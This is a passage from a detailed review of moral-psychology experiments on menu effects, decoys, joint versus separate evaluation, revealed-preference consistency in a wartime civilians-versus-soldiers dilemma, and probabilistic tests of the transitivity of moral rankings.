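In the second experiment, Wiegmann and Meyer counted only the people who pushed or did nothing. The share of them who pushed rose from 56% with two options to 75% with six (p = 0.02), which they take as support for Unger. This rise violates Luce's constant odds, but it could occur without anyone changing their mind about pushing. Someone might think it best to divert the train onto five people, second best to do nothing, and worst to push. She will do nothing when the only alternative is pushing, and divert the train when she can. If people like her choose the new options instead of doing nothing, the share who push rises among those still counted.

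A stricter test relies on the fact that, if everyone has a fixed ranking, adding options can reduce the share of people who choose an existing option but can't increase it. In the second experiment, the share who pushed fell from 56% to 52%, which is compatible with fixed rankings.

In the third experiment the share rose from 29% with two options to 71% with six. Part of this rise probably comes from the wording, so the failure of the test is less decisive than it looks. Wiegmann and Meyer had changed the two-option question to ask whether Carl should "do the proposed action", yes or no, while the six-option question still asked which option he should choose. When the two-option question had also asked which option to choose, 56% had picked pushing.

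The order of the questions gives better evidence. Only 29% of people answered yes to the yes-or-no question about pushing when it came first, but 74% did when it followed the six-option case. As in Di Nucci's survey, the earlier case influenced answers to the later one. Asking the yes-or-no question first also influenced answers to the six-option case, but more weakly.

Training in philosophy does not seem to prevent the effect. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, found that extra options raised the ratings of pushing, and that expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than laypeople. This counts against the "expertise defence", the view that philosophers' intuitions about such cases are reliable even if other people's are not. It does not settle the matter for other kinds of case, and Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise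 in Moral Judgments*, still described the general issue as "anything but settled" when introducing a larger study of irrelevant factors.

### A rescue plan that should make no difference

Adding an option can also make people more likely to choose a similar option that is plainly better. This is called the attraction effect. The better option dominates the added one (the decoy), meaning that it is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

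Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested this with rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. The choice is hard because the plans would save almost the same number on average, 10 and 9.9. In one version, a third plan had a 40% chance of saving 22. Plan A dominates it, but plan B does not, because B has a lower chance of success. In the other version, the third plan had a 25% chance of saving 33, so B dominated it and A did not. A person who picks A in the first version and B in the second has reversed their ranking of A and B, though neither plan changed. One explanation is that A is hard to compare with B but is obviously better than the third plan in the first version, and people take that as a reason to choose A.

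Here the same people saw both versions, unlike Shallow and colleagues' students, and the number of options stayed the same. Each of 51 students answered ten such pairs of questions. They chose the same plan both times in most pairs, and reversed in the predicted direction in a tenth to a fifth of them. Ordinary wavering would also produce some reversals, but about equally in both directions. The share of reversals that favored the dominating plan was 84% when the decoy was worse than that plan in one respect, and 76% when it was worse in both. When both A and B dominated the third plan, so that it gave no reason to favor either, the figure was 33%, but there were too few reversals to distinguish this from half.

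Hao and Lewis then tried other moral choices with 475 people online, who answered the two versions of each on separate days. The effect appeared when participants chose between kinds of injury in an unavoidable car accident (79% of reversals favored the dominating option) and when they chose which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail (63% or 71%, depending on the decoy). It did not appear in two shopping dilemmas, where participants weighed the price of a laptop or a pair of boots against how the company treated its workers. Hao and Lewis suspect that the prices were too close together, so people chose based on the treatment of workers.

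The researchers dropped another dilemma, about rescuing survivors of different ages, because more than 40% of people chose the option that was supposed to be dominated. Many participants evidently did not share the researchers' assumption about which ages should take priority. This is a general difficulty with moral decoys, because people agree that saving 25 people is better than saving 22 but agree much less about whom to save first.

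### One case at a time, or two together

In separate evaluation a person judges one option without seeing the other, and in joint evaluation the person sees both. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee compared the two methods using a pair of second-hand dictionaries. One had 10,000 words and was in very good condition, while the other had 20,000 words and was in fair condition. When each person saw only one dictionary, the smaller one got the higher average price, but when people saw both, the larger one did. Few people know whether 10,000 words is a lot for a dictionary without another to compare it with.

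The number of lives saved can work in the same way. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people in all. They compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. For example, one option might be to kill someone with one's own hands to save 100 people, and the other to set off a machine that kills someone and saves 5.

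The same team's 2023 poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives average ratings of how right these acts were. When people saw only one kind of killing, direct killing averaged 0.13 and indirect killing 1.32. When they saw both, direct killing averaged 0.59 and indirect killing 0.50. The change is statistically reliable (p = 0.01), but the 0.09-point lead for direct killing is tiny compared with the standard deviation of almost 3. Joint evaluation is therefore more accurately described as removing the preference for indirect killing than as creating the opposite preference. The published article also reports the reversal in another study with separate groups and in one where the same people judged the acts both separately and together.

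Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, did something similar with trolleys. In their dropping case, a switch opens a trap door and drops a large man in front of a boxcar, killing him but saving five workmen. In their diverting case, a switch sends a boxcar onto a side track, killing one workman but saving three. They asked 300 people online what they would do. A third of the participants considered both emergencies at once, with time to use only one switch.

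| Case shown | Drop the man | Divert the boxcar | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping only | 41% | | 59% |
| Diverting only | | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both at once | 45% | 18% | 37% |

Diverting went from the more popular act to the least popular option. In a second experiment, people who had chosen to do nothing had to name a second choice. Of the 30 who said what they would do, 19 chose dropping and 9 chose diverting. The results were similar for what they should do. In a third experiment, people judged how moral the two acts were. Those who saw only one case rated diverting 6.0 and dropping 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who saw both rated dropping slightly more moral, by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5 (p = 0.035).

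Barak-Corren and colleagues think joint evaluation pushes people towards principles they can easily put into words, such as "save the most lives" or "do no harm". Diverting is best only under a subtler principle, which permits killing someone as a side effect but not as a means. Few people can state that principle, so diverting loses support when people have to reconcile the two cases.

Another reason is that diverting has worse consequences in the combined case. When a person sees only the diverting case, diverting kills one workman and leaves nobody else in danger. When she sees both emergencies, diverting also leaves the five on the other track to die, so six people die, compared with four if she drops the man. Someone with stable views could therefore divert when she sees only the diverting case and drop the man when she sees both.

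The rise in doing nothing is harder to explain this way. Doing nothing lets eight people die in the combined case and three in the diverting case, so fewer people should have chosen it in the combined case. Yet the share choosing it rose from 24.5% to 37%. In the second experiment, it rose from 12.5% to 34.5% when people said what they would do, and from 27% to 36% when they said what they should do, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that some people may have done nothing to avoid choosing between two terrible acts.

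### Choosing, rating and matching

People's rankings should also stay the same when researchers ask for them in a different way. This requirement is called procedure invariance, and Landy and colleagues tested it with three tasks.

In a choice task, the participant says which act is more right, killing one person directly to save 100 or killing one indirectly to save 5. In a rating task, she gives each act a score, and the act with the higher score ranks first. In a matching task, she fills in a missing number to make two acts equally right, as in "Killing one person indirectly to save 5 is as right as killing one person directly to save ___." If she writes 20, she should think direct killing to save 100 is more right than indirect killing to save 5, since 100 is more than 20. If she writes 500, she should think it is less right.

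The table gives the share of scenarios in which each task put direct killing first, according to the team's poster.

| Who took part | Matching | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| 97 people, matching or choice | 92% | 60% (choice) |
| 93 people, matching or rating | 93% | 53% (rating) |
| 134 students, both sessions, about two weeks apart | 86% | 53% (choice or rating) |

Since the students in the last row did both kinds of task, the 33-point gap means that in at least a third of scenarios, on average, a student put direct killing first when matching but not when choosing or rating. Despite these reversals in individual answers, the majority put direct killing first in every task, though only narrowly in some. Students who said they trusted their intuitions more were somewhat more prone to reversals (a correlation of 0.24).

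In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) explain that matching makes people weigh one quantity against another, while choice and rating draw attention to vivid qualities, such as the violence of an act. They found a similar pattern with cancer treatments in three studies with 500 people. Participants gave more weight to survival, and less to patients' suffering, when matching than when choosing or rating.

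A standard objection to such results is that the tasks measure different things. Someone can think a painting is worth more than a print and still prefer to own the print, so pricing and choosing need not agree. Lemli and Landy reply that this objection does not apply to ethical judgements, because in all three tasks people judge which act is ethically preferable. Their reply is convincing for choice and rating but less so for matching, because a person who thinks it is always wrong to kill someone with her own hands has no honest answer unless the form lets her refuse to give a number.

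One comparison on the poster suggests that this matters. People who were asked whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50 said yes in an average of 4 out of 6 scenarios. Others, who were asked how many lives would have to be saved to make it right, answered 50 or fewer in an average of 5.5 out of 6. Some of those who would have said no may have written a number only because they were asked for one. The same problem could affect *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required* (Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024), which found reversals between matching and the other tasks when 115 people judged how strongly they believed that such killings had each of these three statuses.

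### Rankings made up during the task, or better informed

Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgements in the moment, as shoppers seem to do with preferences. If so, asking people for a ranking may help create it, and asking differently could create a different but equally genuine one.

Alternatively, people may have stable values and learn something relevant from a new option or a side-by-side comparison. The legal scholar John Mikhail describes a trolley that a bystander can turn onto one person or onto an empty track. Turning it onto the person is wrong, even if it would have been permissible without the empty track, and this judgement is coherent. Thomson's argument has the same form, since she thinks it is wrong for the bystander to kill the workman when the bystander could die instead. In such cases the additional option is relevant, so it would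 be a mistake to expect people to ignore it.

This second reading fits the trolley results quite well. Killing two people is harder to defend when killing only one is possible, and diverting a boxcar from three workmen is harder to defend when it means abandoning five. It also fits Landy and colleagues' separate and joint ratings, because people who saw only one act could not compare 100 lives with 5.

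It does not fit the rescue plans so well. A third plan that might save 22 people rather than 25 has no bearing on whether a 40% chance of saving 25 is better than a 30% chance of saving 33. Hao and Lewis suggest that reversals may still come from a sensible strategy for people who cannot calculate every value exactly. When they used gambles for money with the same numbers, the people who reversed more often also chose gambles with higher expected winnings. They found no such link for rescue plans, perhaps because almost everyone already did about as well as possible. But even if using the decoy as a clue is sensible, a person who needs it had not already decided how to rank the two plans.

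The gap between matching and choice is also hard to attribute to better information, because both tasks involve the same two acts. The main alternative to preference construction as an explanation for this gap is that some people cannot express their view in a matching task.

In Wiegmann and Meyer's experiment, people who pushed after seeing six options may have learned from the longer menu that pushing leads to the fewest deaths, or they may have wanted to be consistent with their previous answer. Wiegmann and Meyer point out that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their outcomes, will probably trust the longer menu, while an opponent can say that the numbers distract people from the wrongness of pushing. The experiment does not settle their disagreement, so it does not show which of the two rankings to use.

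## Civilians against soldiers in 21 war scenarios

Most dilemmas in moral psychology force an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge, so they can't show whether people would balance two moral values against each other if they had the chance. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) used a dilemma that allows compromises.

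The story is about a war between two foreign countries, A and B. B's rulers started it against the will of their people, and A is now certain to win. A can fight B's army, which will kill soldiers on both sides, nearly all of them conscripts. It can also bomb B's cities, which will kill civilians but make B surrender sooner, or combine the two. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and enough bombing to save them all would kill 4 million civilians (figures are rounded). Participants choose the answer that feels morally right to them.

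| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed | Civilians spared (c) | Soldiers saved (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Psychologists usually call the top answer deontic, because it respects a ban on harming bystanders, and the bottom one utilitarian, because it leads to the fewest deaths. The three answers in between are compromises.

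### What one choice implies

Suppose someone picks the middle of the five answers, (2, 3), which spares 2 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers. Her choice implies that (2, 3) is at least as right as each of the other four answers, which gives four pairwise judgements.

Her choice also implies comparisons with outcomes that were not on the list. For example, (1, 3) is worse than (1, 4), which was on the list, because a million more soldiers die and no more civilians live. She judged (2, 3) at least as right as (1, 4), so she should also think (2, 3) more right than (1, 3). The same reasoning covers 13 other outcomes, so her single answer gives 18 comparisons in all.

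This inference assumes that saving more people in one group is better if no more people in the other die. Guzmán and colleagues point out that some such assumption is necessary, because a person who thought all outcomes equally right could choose anything without contradicting herself.

Economists call this approach revealed preference, and their standard test of consistency is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. In the war dilemma, it works as follows:

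1. If a person picks x when y is available, her choice reveals x to be at least as right as y.
2. If she picks x when something better than y is available (more lives in one group and no fewer in the other), her choice reveals x to be strictly more right than y.
3. Transitivity links these judgements into chains, so her choices can reveal x to be at least as right as z even if she never saw the two together.
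4. The axiom says that if her choices reveal x to be at least as right as y, directly or through a chain, they must not also reveal y to be strictly more right than x.

In this example of a violation, someone chooses from two sets, each containing every point on a line. In set A, s = 6 − 1.5c, so 1.5 more soldiers die for each additional civilian spared. In set B, s = 8 − 4c, so four more soldiers die for each additional civilian spared. The person picks (c, s) = (0.4, 5.4) from A and (1.6, 1.6) from B.

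In A, she could have spared as many civilians as in her pick from B, 1.6 million, and saved 6 − 1.5 × 1.6 = 3.6 million soldiers, which is 2 million more. She turned that option down, so she must think her pick from A is more right than her pick from B. But in B, she could have spared as many civilians as in her pick from A, 0.4 million, and saved 8 − 4 × 0.4 = 6.4 million soldiers, which is 1 million more. She turned that down too, so she must also think her pick from B is more right than her pick from A.

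Her two choices contradict each other, although neither was available in the other set. The choices also look odd without any algebra, since she spared a tenth of the civilians when sparing each one meant losing 1.5 soldiers, but four-fifths when it meant losing four. After her choice from A, she could have stayed consistent by sparing fewer than 0.8 million civilians in B, the number at which the two lines cross.

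Afriat's 1967 theorem connects GARP to utility. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a consumer's choices are consistent with maximizing some continuous, increasing utility function exactly when they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Testing GARP therefore means looking for cycles in choices from whole sets, much as one looks for them in pairwise answers.

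### 1,745 people and 42 wars each

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each person judged 21 scenarios in random order. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and bombing saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers for each civilian it killed, so it always reduced the total number of deaths. Each scenario had a list of two to seven answers, and six of the lists offered only the two extremes.

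Everyone judged the same 21 scenarios twice, once in a baseline version and once in another version, in either order. In the baseline, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Each of the other versions changed one of these facts, so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

| | Civilians supported the war | Nobody willing (baseline) | Soldiers volunteered |
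|---|---|---|---|
| People | 845 | 1,745 | 900 |
| Compromised at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Switched between the extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Always spared every civilian | 9% | 14% | 36% |
| Always saved every soldier | 29% | 17% | 10% |

Across both versions they saw, 71% of people compromised at least once. Few of these compromises can have been slips, because people who compromised did so in an average of about 9 of the 15 scenarios that allowed it, and 85% of them did so at least three times.

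To measure inconsistency, the researchers counted contradictory pairs of outcomes. The method comes from *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002), which tested whether unselfish behavior fits a consistent set of preferences. In an example from the war study's supplement, a single cycle through five outcomes counts as 15 violations. In simulations, the maximum for the 21 scenarios was 152. The table gives the results for the baseline version.

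| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median | Worst tenth have at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 | 5 |
| Those who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 | 7 |
| Random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 | 90 |
| Answers mixed from different people | about 0% | 5% | 45 | 78 |
| Perfect record with one answer changed | 39% | 76% | 1 | 15 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of people had no violations. This test is much harder to pass than a check for cycles among three options.

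The 71% still slightly overstates the support for the axiom, because about 31% of people gave the same extreme answer all 21 times, which can't violate it. These people account for more than two-fifths of the perfect records. The 59% among people who compromised is better evidence.

The comparison with mixed answers is also easier to beat than it looks. Guzmán and colleagues built these simulated people by drawing each of the 21 answers from a different participant, so that they would react to the numbers as the participants did on average. A simulated person may therefore refuse to bomb anyone in one scenario and bomb everyone in the next, because the two answers came from people with opposite views. The last row is a more demanding comparison, using the answers of real participants with perfect records after one answer was changed at random. The actual participants did better than that.

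Nobody saw the same version of a scenario twice, so the experiment didn't measure whether people would give the same answer again. Unlike tests that model noisy answers, a count of violations can't distinguish slips from real conflicts.

### How much a civilian counts

People's answers also changed in a sensible direction between versions. Across all 21 scenarios, 69% of participants always spared at least as many civilians when the civilians had opposed the war as when they had supported it, and always saved at least as many soldiers when the soldiers were conscripts as when they had volunteered. Fewer than 1% of the simulated people did the same.

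To estimate how much weight people gave each group, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function to the average answers. They call it a rightness function. It has two parameters: α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1, and σ measures how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers each civilian's death would save. The estimates of σ were close to 2 in all three versions. At exactly 2, the rightness of an outcome is

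v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Because of the square roots, each extra million lives in a group adds less than the million before, so the function favors a mix.

The weight on civilians was 0.49 when they had supported the war, 0.61 when nobody was willing and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. If any point between the extremes were available in the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, these estimates would imply saving about 61% of the soldiers in the first case, 49% in the second and 26% in the third.

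The function fits the averages very closely, but an average can look like a compromise even when no individual compromises. If half of a group always saved every soldier and the other half always spared every civilian, the group would save 50% of the soldiers on average. Thurstone's scale of crimes had a similar problem. The researchers calculated the violation counts for each person separately, so averaging doesn't affect them in this way.

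### The moral trade-off system and Greene's reply

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people evolved a moral trade-off system because our ancestors often had to balance conflicting obligations. They propose that it has three parts. One weighs the conflicting values and builds a temporary rightness function for the situation, another represents the available options, and the last finds the option that scores highest on that function. All three work unconsciously, as visual processing does, and the person is aware only that one option feels most right.

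They argue that their results refute the dual-process theory of the psychologist Joshua Greene. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, divides that theory into two claims, that automatic processing generates deontological judgements and that controlled processing generates utilitarian ones. The war experiment did not measure speed or effort, so it tests neither claim directly. It mainly tests a further idea from 2012, when Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm whose command not to harm is non-negotiable, meaning that people can't weigh it against other values. Greene and Cushman admitted that this was speculative and called for a test. If they were right, people should compromise only by accident.

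Greene (2023) replied in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment...* that his theory allows for such answers. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) say that this misses their main point, that people's compromises were consistent with one another. A later version of Greene's theory holds that the brain integrates emotional aversion with an assessment of the consequences. Cosmides and colleagues object that this version does not specify how many civilians should die in a given scenario and has no mechanism to keep 21 such answers consistent.

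The number of compromises is strong evidence against Greene and Cushman on non-negotiability if the war dilemma sets off the alarm, but it may not. In Greene's original account, as Quinlan and Cohen (2025) describe it in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, the thought of pushing someone to their death provokes a strong emotional reaction, but the thought of pulling a lever does not. Choosing a bombing strategy for a foreign country from a list seems closer to pulling a lever. Guzmán and colleagues expected an alarm because the bombing of cities caused outrage in the Second World War, but they did not measure whether their participants felt any.

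Quinlan and Cohen object to the dual-process theory because researchers infer how people reasoned from the answers they gave. A person may save the larger group without utilitarian reasoning, for example by answering at random. Quinlan and Cohen make the same objection to process dissociation, the technique that Simpson used. The trade-off system faces a version of this problem too, because it is also a mental process inferred from a pattern of answers.

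### Consistent answers without weighing

Someone who always spares every civilian satisfies the axiom perfectly. The supplement to the war study expresses her rule as a ranking of outcomes by the number of civilians spared, with soldiers considered only to break ties. Her ordering is complete and transitive, but she has not balanced anything, because she would not give up one civilian for any number of soldiers. Someone who always saves every soldier also satisfies the axiom. Guzmán and colleagues accept that Greene's theory can explain such people, so they base their argument on those who compromised. They claim that "no inflexible rule" can produce compromises that satisfy the axiom.

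That claim is false. A person could always pick the middle answer on the list or, if there are two middle answers, the one that saves more soldiers. In each of the 21 scenarios, this answer has the largest product c × s, with ties going to the outcome that saves more soldiers. In the list above, (2, 3) has a product of 6, and the other two compromises have products of 3 and 4. Because this person always picks the top option in one fixed ranking, they never violate the axiom, and they choose a compromise in all 15 scenarios that allow one.

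A person following this rule may not have read any of the numbers. Her answer depends entirely on which other options are listed, an extreme form of menu dependence, but the test doesn't detect this because every list runs from one extreme to the other. Lists that left out one of the extremes would reveal it, because they would change the middle answer without changing a stable ranking.

But hardly anyone can have followed the rule in both versions of the story. Guzmán and colleagues report that 78% of people changed at least some answers between versions, and that 367 people gave the same extreme answer throughout. So at most about 26 people gave identical answers in both versions while compromising or switching between extremes across scenarios.

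Simple rules are a bigger problem for the claim that the process is unconscious, because a person can follow one deliberately and still be consistent. Guzmán and colleagues argue that nobody could stay consistent by deliberate reasoning, because they would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between outcomes. But a person who decides to save half of the soldiers and spare half of the civilians doesn't have to remember any previous answer. If every point on the line is available, this rule maximizes the number of soldiers saved times the number of civilians spared, and any other fixed split also maximizes some utility function. The session lasted about 15 minutes, which gave participants roughly 20 seconds for each of the 42 judgements, long enough to apply such a rule. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which economists deliberately chose the same extreme option every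 time to avoid embarrassing inconsistencies.

A fixed split doesn't fit the average answers well, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them. A rule that adjusts the split in this way would fit better, but someone who follows it is weighing soldiers against civilians, perhaps consciously. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that many people weighed the two groups consistently, but much weaker evidence that an unconscious system did the weighing. Economists usually say only that people choose *as if* they were maximizing a function, and Afriat's theorem supports no more than that. Guzmán and colleagues also claim that the function exists, for a time, in the person's memory.

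## Seven kinds of wrongdoing compared again and again

The war experiment could not separate slips from real conflicts. Doing so requires asking the same person to make the same comparison many times and recording how often she chooses each option. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) did this with 28 people, who compared violations of seven moral principles two at a time, making 21 pairs. The researchers tested each person's answers separately. They call this the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. The claim rests on how they treat inconsistent answers, which many earlier researchers had handled by counting cycles.

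### The stories behind the principles

The seven principles come from moral foundations theory, according to which people have several separate sets of moral intuitions, each evolved to deal with a different social problem. Research of this kind uses the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a collection of 132 one-sentence stories from 2015. Each story begins with "You see" and describes someone violating one principle. Wasson and colleagues, who used the same seven principles to test language models, sorted some of the stories into six sets by severity. The table paraphrases one set and gives each story's average wrongness rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

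| Principle | Violation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical care | A woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel | 3.2 |
| Sanctity | A morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body | 3.2 |
| Emotional care | A man cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman | 3.0 |
| Fairness | Someone cheats at cards against strangers | 2.6 |
| Liberty | A man tells his girlfriend to convert to his religion | 2.5 |
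| Authority | A teenager ignores her parents' curfew | 2.3 |
| Loyalty | A coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for the rival team | 1.9 |

About 30 people read each vignette and said why the act in it was wrong. A vignette stayed in the set if at least 60% gave the intended reason and fewer than 20% gave any other single reason. Up to 40% of readers may therefore see a different wrong in a vignette, so choosing between two vignettes is not purely a comparison of two principles.

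The stories also differ in severity. In all six sets, the physical-care story has a higher rating than the loyalty story. A similar difference may partly explain why, according to Wasson and colleagues, most people in the 2025 study ranked physical-care violations as the worst and loyalty violations as the least bad.

This makes it harder to say what a person is ranking. It matters less for whether she has a ranking, because a test of transitivity works whatever the seven options represent.

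### Why a count of cycles misleads

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on intransitive choice in 1969. He used five gambles and gave each participant all 10 pairs 20 times, with other questions in between (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, *Transitivity of Preferences*, 2011). In gambles of this kind, a better chance of winning comes with a smaller prize. Suppose that A is a 30% chance of $50, B a 35% chance of $47 and C a 40% chance of $44. Someone who ignores differences of five percentage points will choose A over B and B over C, because the prizes are bigger. But she may notice the ten-point difference between A and C and choose C for its better chance of winning, which completes a cycle.

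Tversky's participants did not always give the same answer to the same pair, so he counted someone as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. He then tested whether these majority choices were transitive and concluded that some people's were not.

Other researchers have asked each question once and counted the cycles. With seven options, occasional slips make this count unreliable. A judge who follows one fixed ranking 90% of the time on every pair averages about two slips in one run through the 21 pairs and has a 78% chance of producing at least one cycle.

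Comparing the number of cycles with chance doesn't help much either. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober criticize a common test that counts people as intransitive only if their answers contain cycles more often than random answers would. With seven options, almost all random answer patterns contain a cycle, so a person who produced one in 99 runs out of 100 would pass as transitive.

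The number of cycles is unreliable too, because one odd answer can create several, as the dog's choice of apple over meat did. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a single reversal among 102 options creates 100 cycles.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, show how much the method can matter. They reanalyzed an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) that resembled Tversky's, with five lotteries and 20 repetitions of each pair. Kalenscher and colleagues had used their own index to classify 18 of 30 participants as intransitive. Brown and colleagues instead tested which of several probabilistic models best explained each person's choices.

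| Best model for the person's choices | 18 people intransitive on the index | 12 others |
|---|---|---|
| A model that requires transitivity | 3 | 11 |
| A model that allows cycles | 6 | 1 |
| Evidence too weak to say | 9 | 0 |

A higher score on the index did not even mean stronger evidence of intransitivity. One participant scored 0.30, only just enough to count as intransitive, but her choices were very strong evidence against both transitive models. Another scored 0.42, yet the evidence favored a transitive model. The six people in the middle row may not be intransitive either, since the models that best fit their choices allow cycles but don't require them.

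### One ranking with errors, or several rankings

A person who answers the same question differently at different times may have one ranking but make mistakes, or may change her mind. The three models in the 2025 study differ in which of these they assume and in how many mistakes they allow.

The weak utility model assumes that a person has a single ranking but makes mistakes. For every pair in which x ranks above y, she chooses x with a probability of at least 1/2. The strict version also assumes a single ranking but allows far fewer mistakes. Wasson and colleagues use a version they call the high certainty model, in which she chooses the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 9/10 on every pair.

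The general random utility model assumes that a person changes her mind. Her utilities vary from one occasion to the next, so her ranking may too, but each ranking is transitive and she follows it without error. The probability that she chooses x over y is the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this model with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser two places to meet. She chooses the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. The student suspects that she is irrational. In fact she always picks the place closer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days:

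| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

She has a consistent ranking each day, but her majority choices across days form a cycle for the same reason that the majority preferences of three voters can. Tversky's criterion would have counted her as intransitive.

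Varying rankings cannot produce just any set of probabilities, however. Suppose a person ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time. The first fails in 10% of her rankings and the second in another 10%, so both hold in at least 80%, and in all of those x is above z. She must therefore choose x over z at least 80% of the time. The general rule is called the triangle inequality:

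P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

Here P(xy) is the probability of choosing x over y, and the inequality must hold for any three options, no matter which is x, which is y and which is z.

Neither kind of model is a special case of the other. Suppose a judge compares physical cruelty (x), cheating (y) and disloyalty (z) two at a time and says which is worse.

| P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Weak utility | Strict (9/10) | Random utility |
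|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.6 | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The judge in the top row always calls cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, but she calls cruelty worse than disloyalty only half the time. She fits the weak utility model because she follows the ranking cruelty, cheating, disloyalty at least half the time on every pair. She does not fit the random utility model because 1 + 1 − 0.5 is 1.5, which exceeds the model's limit of 1. If each of her answers came from a transitive ranking, that ranking would always be cruelty, cheating, disloyalty, and she would never call disloyalty worse than cruelty.

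With probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the judge's majority answers form a cycle, so no single ranking can satisfy the weak utility model. The random utility model still allows these probabilities, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is only 0.8. The judge could produce them over just five occasions. On two, she ranks cruelty worst, then cheating, then disloyalty. On the other three, her rankings from worst to least bad are cheating, disloyalty, cruelty; disloyalty, cruelty, cheating; and disloyalty, cheating, cruelty.

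The judge with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.6 did not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, but she fits both of the lenient models. Fitting those models is therefore not enough to justify putting a person's judgements on a Bradley–Terry scale. Such a scale also requires strong stochastic transitivity, under which her P(xz) of 0.6 would have to be at least 0.73.

For up to five options, a researcher can test the random utility model by checking the triangle inequality for every three options. With more options, a set of probabilities can pass all these checks even though no mixture of rankings would produce it, so the model imposes further inequalities. Wasson and colleagues avoid listing these inequalities for seven principles. They write out all 5,040 possible rankings and have a computer search for weights that reproduce all 21 choice probabilities, and the model fails if no such weights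 exist.

Preferences can change and still be transitive, as in the adviser example. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports the same pattern in people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Participants chose 15 times between each pair of five items, and the researchers tested the choices with the triangle inequality.

### What the answers of 28 people show

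The answers of all 28 people in the moral study were consistent with both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. The strict utility model did poorly. Bayesian model selection favored transitive preferences that vary.

The poor result for the strict version is unsurprising. One close pair is enough to make it fail, and anyone who compares seven kinds of wrongdoing will probably find two of them about equally bad. On a Bradley–Terry scale, choosing the worse of two neighbors 90% of the time means odds of 9 to 1. The top and bottom of the ranking are six such steps apart, so the odds between them are about 531,000 to 1. Someone can have a fairly clear moral ranking without being nearly that certain.

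Everyone passed the other two tests, but how impressive that is depends partly on how much each model allows. With 21 pairs, each person has 21 choice probabilities, one per pair, each between 0 and 1. The weak utility model allows only 0.24% of the possible combinations of these probabilities, and the strict version, with a minimum of 9/10, allows about five in a billion billion. With three options, the weak utility model allows 75% of combinations and the random utility model allows two-thirds.

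Tables by Brown and colleagues indicate roughly what share of the possible combinations of choice probabilities the random utility model allows with five options. The tables report Bayes factors, which here measure how much better a model explains a person's choices than a rival that allows any probabilities. With their method, a model that certainly holds for a person gets a Bayes factor of 1 divided by the share of combinations it allows. The weak utility model allows 11.7% of combinations with five options, so its maximum is 8.53, which several participants reached. The highest Bayes factor for the random utility model, in which a person's transitive ranking varies, was 19.54, so that model can't allow much more than 5% of combinations.

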